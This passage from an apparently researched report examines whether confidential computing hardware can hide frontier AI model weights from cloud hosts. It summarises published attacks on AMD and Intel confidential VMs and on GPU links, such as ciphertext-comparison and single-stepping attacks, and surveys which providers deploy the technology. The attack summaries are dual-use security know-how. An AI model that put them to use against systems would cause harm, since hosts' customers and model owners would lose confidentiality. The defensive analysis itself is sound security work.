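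*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) describes a slower attack that reads a confidential VM's memory by comparing ciphertexts. It uses the hypervisor's functions for moving the VM's pages to new addresses. Each move encrypts the page again, and the encryption is deterministic, so the host can test a guess by comparing the secret's ciphertext with that of known data at the same address.

Guessing a random key in whole 16-byte blocks would take far too many guesses, but Schlüter and colleagues also exploited the way programs in the VM access memory, which let them work out one byte at a time. A byte has only 256 possible values, so in the ideal case a 32-byte key would take at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses. In their tests, they read kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords.

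Two more attacks followed in 2026. StackWarp can redirect a program inside the VM or manipulate its data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack can recover a private key from a single faulty signature and run code in the VM's kernel. Fabricked targets Infinity Fabric, the connection between the parts of an AMD processor. According to Tom's Hardware, it lets a malicious cloud host silently read a confidential VM's memory and forge attestation reports.

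| Attack | What the host could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Read and change the VM's memory; forge its attestation hash | BIOS update |
| Heracles (2025) | Read the VM's memory, including keys | Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 should block the comparison |
| StackWarp (2026) | Recover a private key; run code in the VM's kernel | Microcode from July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked (2026) | Read the VM's memory; forge attestation reports | Firmware for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |

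Researchers at ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, but AMD did not publish its guidance until April 2026. Keeping a flaw secret gives the manufacturer time to write a fix, but for those eight months providers could not have known to demand one, and a host that had found the same flaw independently could have exploited it.

### Software attacks on Intel TDX

Published software attacks on TDX mostly infer secrets from how a program behaves. In single-stepping, the host interrupts the VM after each instruction. If the program behaves differently depending on whether a bit of a secret key is one or zero, the host can reconstruct the key from the steps it observes.

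Gu and colleagues include several studies of this kind in their list of known TDX flaws. TDXdown (2024) combined single-stepping with counting instructions, and TDXploit (2025) introduced new techniques for single-stepping and cache attacks, which infer what data a program used from the state of the CPU's caches. TELESCOPE (2026) leaks encrypted data through performance counters on a sibling core, which record events such as cache misses and which engineers normally use to diagnose slow programs.

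Heckler, an older attack from 2024, affected both manufacturers. According to SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*, a malicious hypervisor injects interrupts into the VM to change its data or how a program runs. Unlike an attack that only observes, this could let the host bypass a check meant to stop it.

Gu and colleagues write that the known flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP require timely firmware and microcode updates. For TDX, a provider should also check Intel's advice on each attack, because an update may make single-stepping harder without removing every leak. To reduce what the host could learn, the image should decrypt the weights file with the CPU's built-in AES instructions, which avoid the key-dependent table lookups that cache attacks exploit. It should also use a well-tested library for the private key with which the VM decrypts the broker's reply.

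TDX seems the better choice against a hostile hypervisor. Wilke's University of Lübeck dissertation explains that TDX stops software attackers from reading or writing a VM's ciphertext, while SEV-SNP stops them only from writing it. The Heracles attack depends on being able to read the ciphertext. The choice is less clear for a provider that is also worried about interposers, because TEE.fail extracted Intel's attestation keys but not AMD's.

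### How to confirm that a fix is in place

A model provider that wants protection from its cloud host should find the first fixed firmware version in the manufacturer's security bulletin, which for Fabricked is AMD-SB-3034, and make it the minimum in the broker's release policy. Tom's Hardware advises organisations to ask their cloud provider whether it has deployed the firmware fix for Fabricked, which is sound advice for most customers but useless if the cloud provider is the adversary.

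The provider must check that this version number appears in the signed attestation report. A server's BIOS version is different from the firmware versions in the report, and a BIOS update may contain several pieces of firmware. If the bulletin gives only a BIOS version, the provider should ask the manufacturer which field in the report changes. It can then test the policy by checking that the broker refuses a machine with the old firmware.

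Attacks that forge reports complicate this check. RMPocalypse changes the hash and the debug setting, which the processor stores with the VM's other metadata. AMD's security processor adds the firmware versions separately, and AMD derives the signing key partly from them. A report from an unpatched machine should therefore still show the old firmware versions, even if it misidentifies the program in the VM. A provider should ask AMD whether Fabricked can also change the reported versions before relying on this check against it.

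Some protections, such as ciphertext hiding, work only if the host turns them on, so requiring a minimum version is not enough. The broker should also require evidence in the report that ciphertext hiding is active.

### HyperTheft and ciphertext patterns

HyperTheft (2024) recovered a neural network's weights from patterns in the ciphertext of a confidential VM. It is the most direct precedent for this kind of theft, but it attacked models that ran on the CPU. For each request, the CPU reads such a model's weights from memory and writes intermediate results back, so an observer gets many patterns to analyse.

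The method built on earlier attacks that extracted cryptographic keys from SEV-SNP virtual machines. Some of these attacks used a dictionary of ciphertexts, as TEE.fail later did. In others, which *Cipherfix* (2022) calls collision attacks, the attacker only observes when a ciphertext repeats.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea with Relocate-Vote. The host can use the command that moves a page to bring data from different addresses to a single address, where equal data has equal ciphertext, and count how often each value occurs. Frequent values could help someone studying weights, since a model whose weights are rounded to few bits contains many repeated values.

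Intel's TDX stops HyperTheft by keeping the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. AMD's ciphertext hiding does the same, but only on Zen 5 processors and only if the host has enabled it. A provider that rents Azure's H100 machine, which uses SEV-SNP, should find out which generation of processor the machine has. Neither protection stops an interposer.

In *SNPeek*, a notice about a research toolkit for measuring leaks from confidential VMs, AMD classes the toolkit's side channels as known, documented and outside the scope of its promises. It also points to two Zen 5 features, ciphertext hiding and a protection for performance counters.

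A confidential GPU makes HyperTheft harder even on an older AMD processor. The GPU computes with the weights in its own memory, where the host sees no ciphertext of individual values. The weights pass through the VM's memory mainly while the model loads, and the host sees the ciphertext of each block only a few times. On such a machine, the keys in the VM are a much easier target for the host than the weights.

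### What the traffic to the GPU still reveals

According to *CloakLM*, in the Hermes attack (2021), an observer of an ordinary PCIe link to the GPU could reconstruct a model without any loss of accuracy. Confidential mode encrypts the data that Hermes read, but it leaves some metadata exposed. Gu and colleagues examined six paths between the VM and an H100 for such leaks.

| Path | Protected | Exposed to the host |
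|---|---|---|
| Management commands | Contents | Queue data, which the host can also change |
| Small transfers by the driver | Contents | Rough size, through timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | The moment a new report arrives |
| Movement of memory pages | Contents; queues of the main channels | Queue data of the setup channel, which the host can also change |
| Memory wiping | Commands against alteration | Commands; completion signals, which the host can also change |
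| CUDA, including the weights | Unknown | Unknown |

The driver sends management commands to the GPU through a queue in shared memory. The commands are encrypted, but the host can read the queue's headers and pointers. The queue's address table begins with its own address, so the host can find the queue quickly by checking whether each 4,096-byte page starts with that page's address. On the researchers' 64 GB virtual machine, this means checking about 16 million pages.

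Once the host has located the queue, it can see when the driver sends a command and how many queue slots the command takes up. If a command takes up more than one slot, the host can often infer its type from its length. By changing the pointers, the host might also make the GPU skip a command, repeat it or execute it out of order. It can't write its own commands because it lacks the key. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity.

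For the second path, Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 small transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. The host can therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones, but not much more. They recommend making all these transfers take the same time or adding random delays.

The unprotected signals after memory wiping look more serious, because the host might falsely report that a wipe is complete. The leftover data would still be behind the GPU's firewall, though, and the firmware erases the whole memory at the next reset. The signals are unprotected because SEC2, the engine that wipes the memory, can decrypt data but can't encrypt it. Gu and colleagues could not find a reason for this design and ask NVIDIA to explain it.

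The host could learn from these leaks when a model is busy and perhaps something about its structure. For example, if the serving software loads one layer at a time, pauses in the traffic might reveal the number of layers, which would be of some use to a thief who also needs the architecture. But Gu and colleagues did not steal any weights, and nothing they found on the five paths they could inspect would give the host the weights' values.

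The weights take the sixth path, which runs through closed CUDA software that the researchers could not inspect. Finding no flaws on the other paths would be only weak evidence that this one is safe, because each path has its own software and data formats.

Gu and colleagues disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Among the drivers they examined, earlier versions signed wiping commands with a key that also served other purposes, while newer ones have two separate keys for wiping. One of these is still unused and may eventually encrypt the commands. A provider should ask NVIDIA which of the findings it has fixed and in which driver version.

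### Attacks by other customers

Some well-publicized GPU attacks come from a co-tenant, meaning another customer whose programs run on the same server or even the same GPU. These attacks have little bearing on the threat from a hostile host.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack between two customers with separate GPUs in one server. Both GPUs use the server's main memory, so heavy traffic from one slows the other. One customer, the attacker, repeatedly times reads from his own memory. When the reads take longer, he knows the other customer's model is writing an answer.

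The length of the slowdown indicates the length of the answer. In the best case, the attacker's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, so they put the answers in almost perfect order by length. With some models, the attacker could also tell when the model refused a request, because its refusals were shorter. But in tests with the three larger models, the attack failed in three of nine runs because the program couldn't separate one answer from the next.

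Song and colleagues used RTX-class GPUs and do not list confidential mode among their test settings. Their results suggest that confidential mode would weaken the signal, because transfers through a staging buffer produced no signal in their tests. A standard vLLM setup that moved its key-value cache to main memory also did not leak, because it wrote in short bursts. The channel requires sustained writes to main memory averaging about 2 GB per second or more, which a model that fits in GPU memory rarely produces.

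The attack reveals information about customers' conversations, not the weights. The host doesn't need it because it can watch the volume of encrypted traffic in the staging buffer directly. A provider that rents a whole server has no co-tenants. If the server is shared, placing customers on different memory controllers almost eliminates the signal, reducing the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3 in Song and colleagues' test.

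GPUBreach and related attacks exploit Rowhammer, an effect in which accessing one row of memory very frequently flips bits in neighboring rows. Researchers demonstrated them on cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100 and B200 use HBM, but this doesn't prove that HBM is immune. The stronger reason to discount these attacks is that the attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU, and when the GPU belongs to a single confidential VM, the host can't submit work to it without that VM's keys.

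### Leaks through the provider's own software

The provider can also accidentally expose its secrets. Data leaving a confidential VM passes through devices and software that the host controls. As Gu and colleagues explain, the software in the VM has to encrypt this data itself, usually with TLS for network traffic and LUKS for disks. If it doesn't, the host can read the data, and attestation won't reveal the mistake.

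Keys often leak through logs. When a serving program fails, it may log its start options and environment variables, and many companies pass keys in environment variables. If the image sends its logs to the host's monitoring service, the host receives the key in plain text. A provider should keep keys out of environment variables, log only a fixed list of harmless fields and send the logs encrypted to its own servers. It should also encrypt or disable the swap file, where the operating system moves data when memory runs short.

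Remote administration tools can give the host control of the entire machine. Standard cloud images often include a guest agent, a small program that lets customers reset a password or run a script from the cloud company's website. The agent takes these instructions from the host, so if the provider leaves it in the image, the host can use it to run a script that copies the weights without breaking any encryption. The provider should build its own image without such an agent, even though this makes repairs less convenient.

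Flaws in the serving software are hard to rule out. The host can send requests like any other customer, and a badly handled request might let the host run code with access to the weights. Some serving programs also contain functions for saving or replacing a model's weights. These are useful during training but dangerous in a public service, so the provider should remove them. The provider can also receive requests in a separate process that has no access to the weights or their key.

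A limit on outgoing traffic, enforced inside the VM, would slow down a theft of the weights. For example, a server that generates 10,000 tokens per second at about four bytes each needs to send only 40 KB per second, and at that rate a terabyte would take about 290 days to copy out. The limit fails if the attacker gains control of the VM's operating system. It also can't protect the key that decrypts the weights, because a 32-byte key fits in a single network packet.

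The image should therefore erase the key as soon as the model has loaded. After that, a flaw that leaks a few bytes can no longer expose the key and, with it, the whole model. The host can force a restart to bring the key back into memory, but it then has to attack while the model loads, and the provider can see the unexpected key request at its broker.

### CloakLM as an added layer

*CloakLM*, a research system from the Georgia Institute of Technology, tries to make data stolen from GPU memory useless. It loads a model's layers in random order and scatters their pages across GPU memory. The serving software tracks where the pages are, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

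In one test, the attackers had a copy of the GPU's memory and knew the model's architecture and one correct answer. They tried different orders of the memory segments until the model reproduced that answer. Without CloakLM, they reconstructed up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not reconstruct even a 64 MB model in that time. With the dummy traffic, copying 48 GB also took more than eight minutes instead of about 45 seconds.

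CloakLM assumes that the serving machine's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy, so these results apply to a weaker adversary than a hostile host. On its own, CloakLM would not stop the easiest attacks by such a host. In a confidential VM, the map would be in protected memory, but a host that breaks into the VM could read both the map and the keys. CloakLM would then add protection only against someone who could read GPU memory but not the VM's memory, for example by probing the memory inside the GPU package.

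Even this attacker might do better than the one in the test, because shuffling changes the order of the pages but leaves their contents readable. At one byte per weight, each 2 MB page still holds about two million correct weights. An attacker could use statistical similarities to work out which pages belong together instead of trying out complete orders, and a large company could spend months on this. *CloakLM* claims only to make theft harder.

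There is also no measurement of CloakLM in confidential mode. The tests used L40S cards, which don't have that mode, and models with at most 30 billion parameters. Shuffling the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow down the answers, but the dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. For the trillion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the dummy traffic would add more than two minutes if all the GPUs load at once, while the encrypted transfer itself should take 12.5 seconds.

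A provider that wants the extra layer should therefore try the shuffling but leave out the dummy traffic. Confidential mode already encrypts the data on the link, and the dummy transfers would take up some of the link's reduced capacity. Fitting CloakLM into the serving software is worthwhile only after the provider has secured the VM, because a host that gets the weights' key can decrypt the original, unshuffled file.

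## Which model providers use it, and for what

No public evidence shows that any company serves a frontier model at scale from a hyperscaler's GPUs while cryptographically hiding the weights from that hyperscaler. Several model providers use confidential mode or have announced that they will, but most of them want to keep users' data private or to protect weights on servers that a customer runs.

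### Three uses of the same mode

In its reference design, NVIDIA distinguishes three parties who have reason to distrust one another: the owner of the model, the company that runs the machines, and the customer whose data the model processes. The providers' projects accordingly have three possible aims:

- hiding weights from a cloud host
- hiding weights from a customer who runs the machine
- hiding users' data from the provider and the host

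A provider that wants to hide its weights checks the machine through its key broker. When the goal is to hide users' data, the user's device encrypts each prompt so that only a key inside the confidential VM can decrypt it. Because the data must be hidden from the provider too, the user needs proof beyond the provider's word that the software in the VM doesn't log prompts or send them elsewhere.

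An announcement about private prompts is not evidence that the weights are hidden from the host, because a service can protect one without protecting the other. For example, it could process every prompt inside a confidential VM but load its weights from an unencrypted file in the host's storage, which the host can copy. A provider could also hide its weights completely from the host and still store every prompt on its own servers.

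| Provider | Hardware | Who is protected from whom | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI accelerators in general | Weights and users' data from anyone outside the TEE | Public call for the technology | 2024 |
| Anthropic | Design not tied to one product | Weights and users' data from the host, among others | Design paper with Pattern Labs | 2025 |
| Microsoft | H100s in Azure | Users' data from Microsoft | Preview with a speech-recognition model | 2024 |
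| Google (Gemini) | Blackwell servers on customers' premises | Weights from the customer; prompts and fine-tuning data from outsiders | Announced, then extended in 2026 | 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs | Weights from the customer; customer's data | On NVIDIA's list of customer stories | Late 2026 |
| Cohere | NVIDIA GPUs with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Users' data from Cohere and the cloud host | On sale | September 2026 |
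| Apple | NVIDIA GPUs for Private Cloud Compute | Users' data from Apple | Planned | Late 2026 |
| Meta | Confidential VMs and NVIDIA GPUs | Users' data from Meta | In production | 2025 |

In the table, only a call for technology and a design paper mention the first aim, hiding weights from a cloud host. The table lists the purposes that the companies or NVIDIA have stated.

### Weights on a customer's own servers

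Banks, hospitals and ministries often keep sensitive data out of the public cloud. According to NVIDIA, this often limits them to open-source models or models they build themselves. The owner of a proprietary model can sell to these customers only by installing the weights on their premises, so protecting the weights there brings in new revenue.

Google uses confidential GPU computing for Gemini. In 2025, it said it would bring Gemini on Blackwell GPUs to Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs on a customer's premises. NVIDIA's *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* describes two layers of protection. The first prevents outsiders from viewing or changing the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data, and the second lets the model's owner guard against unauthorized access and tampering. In April 2026, StorageReview's *nvidia and google cloud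 expand ai hypercomputer platform at next 2026* again linked Gemini on Blackwell to confidential computing, which Google was extending across its AI infrastructure.

Google's deployment of Gemini on customers' premises is the clearest public case of a frontier provider using confidential mode to protect its weights from whoever holds the machine. The customer has much of a cloud host's power, since it owns the building and can open the server. But a customer such as a bank is unlikely to have a hardware laboratory or a competing model, while other hyperscalers have both. Google also chooses these customers and signs contracts with them, and it hasn't disclosed how much it relies on the encryption. Google and NVIDIA cite no outside test of their claims about the protection.

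SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, has a similar arrangement with Dell, which NVIDIA lists on its product page under on-premises security. The two companies use confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs to protect "proprietary model weights and enterprise data in use". The entry doesn't name a model or give the number of customers, so it shows that SpaceXAI and Dell are working on such a product, but not that any large customer runs Grok this way. NVIDIA also lists Deepgram, which makes speech models and works with Fortanix to protect its weights and customers' recordings in regulated data centres.

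In October 2026, Fortanix (2026) announced a version of its service for confidential containers, which it said could run models from frontier labs on a customer's premises without exposing the weights. The company names 23 supporters, including the speech companies Deepgram and Eleven Labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them, and supporting the announcement's general aim is a much weaker commitment than shipping a model.

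Fortanix also offers the service for air-gapped sites, which have no outside network connection. The confidential VM can't contact a broker at the provider's office, so the broker has to be on the customer's site, and the provider must keep the customer from reading its keys. The broker also can't check whether NVIDIA has revoked a GPU's certificate since the last update. A model provider whose servers are at a hyperscaler avoids both problems because they are online.

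### Services that hide users' data

*private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on an AI safety forum, reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run private AI clouds in production. Each company mostly owns both the servers and the models in its service, so no separate cloud host could steal the weights. Encryption may still protect the weights from the company's own staff.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for Apple devices to process themselves. Apple built it on servers with its own chips and publishes the server software so outside researchers can inspect it. NVIDIA now expects its confidential GPUs to "help expand" the service, which implies that the expansion hasn't happened yet. NVIDIA doesn't say in its entry where the GPUs are or whether Apple will publish the software for them. If Apple put them in another company's data centre, it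 would have the same reason as OpenAI or Anthropic to hide its weights from the host.

Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, without showing the messages to Meta. Meta's engineers have said it combines confidential VMs with GPUs in confidential mode, a setup close to what a model provider would rent. An outside review could confirm that messages stay private, but would not show whether the same setup can protect weights from a hostile cloud company.

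In Microsoft's 2023 announcement of Azure's confidential H100 machines, antdl wrote that model providers would be able to check that the operators of an inference service can't extract the weights, and that chatbots could keep prompts secret from the company that runs them. In 2024 Microsoft previewed a confidential inferencing service that used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The service was meant to keep users' recordings private. It didn't test whether weights could be hidden, because OpenAI had published Whisper's weights in 2022. Microsoft both ran the service and wrote the description of its protection.

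All these services still require some trust. The forum post lists the hardware manufacturer, the outside companies that run parts of the network, and the systems that monitor for abuse. A provider that can't read prompts can't easily tell whether someone is using the model to plan an attack. A provider that wants only to hide its weights from the host doesn't have this problem, because it can still read every prompt on its own servers.

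### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, comes closest to the central case. Its Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated installation of its models. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere added an encrypted tier on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. The tier combines a confidential VM, using Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

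Cohere advertises the tier as a way to keep customers' data from both Cohere and the cloud company. The hardware would also protect everything else inside the machine from the cloud company, including the weights. Cohere registers the reference measurements with Intel Trust Authority, and Intel's service checks each confidential VM against them when it starts. A provider that wants to hide its weights from the cloud company also needs this check to be done by someone other than the cloud company.

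Kerner doesn't say whether Cohere keeps the weights encrypted until the VM passes Intel's check. If it doesn't, the cloud company can copy them from its own storage. Cohere discusses its customers' keys in detail but doesn't describe a key for the model.

Cohere's claims about data privacy are also hard to verify so far. Its director of serving inference, Manoj Govindassamy, said that every answer comes with an attestation report on the hardware, software and security policies. Kerner found it unclear whether the system runs a new check for each request or only when the machine starts. Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export data. Until then, customers can verify that Cohere's approved program is running but not what the program does.

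The unpublished code matters less for hiding weights than for protecting customer data, because Cohere wrote the program and wants to keep out only the cloud company. Cohere could therefore be confident that its weights are secret before its customers can be confident that their data is.

Model Vault isn't enough to change the answer to the central question to yes, because Cohere sells separate installations to businesses, whereas a service like ChatGPT sends requests from a huge number of users to the same large fleet. Kerner also reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, stressed trust and control more than model capability when he presented the company's merger with the German firm Aleph Alpha, announced the same day.

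### OpenAI, Anthropic and the central question

In 2024, OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for trusted computing on AI accelerators, with GPUs whose identity could be verified cryptographically and weights that stayed encrypted until they reached the GPU. NVIDIA had released confidential mode for single H100s a few months earlier, so part of this already existed, but not for models spread over many GPUs.

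OpenAI's later published plans concern its users' privacy. The forum post cites a roadmap of advanced security features that OpenAI mentioned while fighting a legal order for users' conversations. The post's author guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are "likely building" private AI clouds, but the guess is mainly about the privacy of prompts.

Anthropic's main public contribution is its 2025 design paper with Pattern Labs, which explains how to build a confidential computing system and which mistakes to avoid. The paper adopts an industry definition that requires a hardware-based TEE with attestation, so a host's promise to keep its staff away from the weights would not qualify. The paper is not evidence that Anthropic runs Claude this way at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic has since published security roadmaps, but a roadmap goal for confidential inference would not show that the company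 had reached it.

There is better evidence about where OpenAI runs its models. In April 2026, NVIDIA reported in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that OpenAI was serving some of its most demanding workloads, including ChatGPT, on Google's GB200 and GB300 racks. Google develops a direct competitor to ChatGPT, so OpenAI has as strong a reason as any provider to hide its frontier model's weights from its host.

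OpenAI was very probably not using NVIDIA's confidential mode on those racks in April, because NVIDIA extended support to Grace Blackwell racks only on 21 October, according to Sina. That day, dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026) described confidential computing for whole racks as something Google still planned to offer. OpenAI could have had early access or built its own protection, but neither company has mentioned this. NVIDIA's April announcement covers confidential computing in a separate section, which opens with Gemini, not OpenAI.

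For other services and later dates, the lack of evidence proves much less. Users have no reason to believe that a service hides their prompts unless it shows them its attestation. If the service only hides weights, it shows its attestation just to the provider's own key broker, and users see the same answers as before. Apart from the provider, only the host and the companies that supply or check the hardware need to know. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore protect part of its fleet without the public noticing, and might prefer to tell attackers as little as possible.

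A provider could show that its weights are protected this way without revealing much. It would have to name the hosts and types of server covered, say who runs the key broker, and confirm that the host's storage holds no unencrypted copy of the weights. An outside auditor could then check the broker's policy for releasing keys and watch it refuse an unapproved machine. The share of the fleet covered also matters, because a single unprotected server running the model at Google would give Google access to all the weights.

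### Hardware coverage and bare metal

No frontier provider is known to have explained publicly why it has not adopted confidential mode to protect its weights from its cloud hosts. The facts behind the usual explanations are mostly documented, but their influence on providers' decisions is inferred.

| Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware arrived late | When NVIDIA and the clouds added each type of machine | That providers would otherwise have adopted it sooner |
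| Large customers want bare metal | Cloud companies sell it to them; NVIDIA added a bare-metal option in October 2026 | That the earlier reliance on confidential VMs put them off |
| Operating it is hard work | Other companies sell services to do that work | How much this counted for large providers |
| Hosts run the service | Hyperscalers sell models through their own services | That hosts resisted being shut out |
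| Contracts and shared ownership suffice | Hyperscalers have invested in model providers | That these ties replace encryption |

The hardware explanation has the strongest support. NVIDIA's eight-GPU B200 servers could hold a very large model, but as late as March 2026 Corvex, a smaller cloud company, announced that it was "among the first" to run confidential computing on them in production (Corvex, 2026). Corvex verified the deployment itself and named no model provider as a customer.

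Protection for racks is newer still. A VentureBeat article on encryption in NVIDIA's Rubin systems calls Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. By then, providers had put large services on Blackwell racks. To adopt confidential computing, they would have had to move those services to smaller servers or wait.

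The use of chips other than NVIDIA's GPUs adds to the delay. elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic also uses Trainium, Inferentia and TPU chips, and that OpenAI made deals with Broadcom and AMD for additional chips in October 2025. Google's first confidential TPU system arrived only in November 2026, and TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that key security details remain unpublished.

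A model provider could adopt confidential GPU computing before all its chips support it, starting with one host where it uses only supported NVIDIA servers. To hide its weights from Microsoft, for example, a provider has to protect every copy on Microsoft's machines, but an unprotected copy at Amazon doesn't give Microsoft the weights. Elsiejang1's warning that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or site is right for a thief who can choose where to attack, but too strict for a particular host.

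Companies that sell bare metal servers also report that large customers prefer them. In *Lambda Bare Metal Instances*, Lambda, another cloud company, promotes direct access to the CPU, memory and GPUs without a hypervisor. It also gives customers access to the server's TPM for attestation. This setup gives customers more control over the software, but it doesn't replace GPU confidential mode.

Until October 2026, NVIDIA's confidential mode relied on a confidential VM, even when customers used containers. This may have discouraged providers whose software runs directly on the server, although a provider can create its own confidential VM on a bare-metal server. NVIDIA's reference architecture for containers does something similar by putting a small protected VM around each group of containers.

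### The work of running it

NVIDIA says on its product page that many supported workloads can move into a protected environment without code changes, provided the infrastructure follows a supported configuration. Higher on the same page, it promises more broadly that customers can move any model without code changes and "with a few keystrokes". The speed tests also contradict this promise, since serving software can lose a third of its throughput unless it is patched.

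Someone also has to keep the servers in a state that passes attestation. Spectro Cloud advertises this as its part of a joint product with Fortanix, which suggests that customers find the work burdensome enough to pay for help. OpenAI and Anthropic have security teams large enough to do it themselves, but they also have far more servers.

The approval work grows with the number of hosts. Lambda says it is rarely the only infrastructure provider for customers at frontier scale. With three hosts, two types of server at each and two firmware versions during an update, a model provider has to approve 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. A mistake in one of them could shut down part of the service or release the key to an unsafe machine. Standard tools would help, but in September 2026 Help Net Security still described OPAQUE's open format for release policies as a developer preview.

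The speed loss is a weaker explanation now that the patches for Blackwell are available. A few per cent of a large fleet still costs a lot of money, but a provider worried about theft could reasonably accept that.

### The host's own service, contracts and shares

When the cloud host runs the service itself, confidential mode protects the weights only if the model provider approves the serving software, which makes extra work for both companies. Hosts may resist such an arrangement, but this is a plausible guess, since no public record shows a hyperscaler refusing one.

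Hiding model weights from the cloud host would make little sense for some pairs of companies. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI and has a licence to use its models. If OpenAI has agreed to let Microsoft run a model, hiding the weights from Microsoft would defeat the agreement. The same reasoning doesn't apply when OpenAI rents computing power from Google, because the rental contract doesn't by itself give Google any right to the model.

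Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they would lose money if a leak damaged it. They also want to keep it as a customer. Both facts probably reduce Anthropic's fear that its hosts will deliberately steal the weights, and a contract can add penalties. But Google also competes with Anthropic by developing its own frontier models.

Contracts and shareholdings restrain the host company but not an intruder or a rogue employee, so confidential mode would add some protection even at a host the provider considers honest. RAND also advises using confidential computing at its fourth security level, which gives providers another reason not to rely on contracts alone.

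Customers have also pressed model providers harder about privacy than about protecting weights. Kerner cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change to its data-retention policy, with Booz Allen keeping the models away from its proprietary cybersecurity work. A provider that can prove it doesn't see prompts might win such customers back. Hiding the weights from Amazon or Google would not change anything for those customers, so the provider's reason to pay for it has to be its own concern about theft.

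### NVIDIA's offer to frontier labs

Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA launched in October 2026, is the first product in this record designed specifically for a frontier provider that distrusts its host. According to NVIDIA, the trusted boundary excludes the infrastructure provider. If the protection works as NVIDIA describes, the product removes two of the practical objections, the need for a confidential VM and the lack of support for Blackwell racks.

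Cohere is the only model provider that Sina names in its report on the launch, and it plans to add the product to Model Vault. Sina also lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing in general. That support could be for the older single-GPU machines.

Smaller clouds may have more reason than hyperscalers to offer this protection quickly. Frontier providers have less history with them and usually no ownership ties, so technical proof can make up for some of the missing trust. Corvex's early B200 deployment is consistent with this, but one company's press release is weak evidence. A hyperscaler that already has OpenAI or Anthropic as a customer gains less by blocking its own access to the weights, unless the customer requires it in the next contract.
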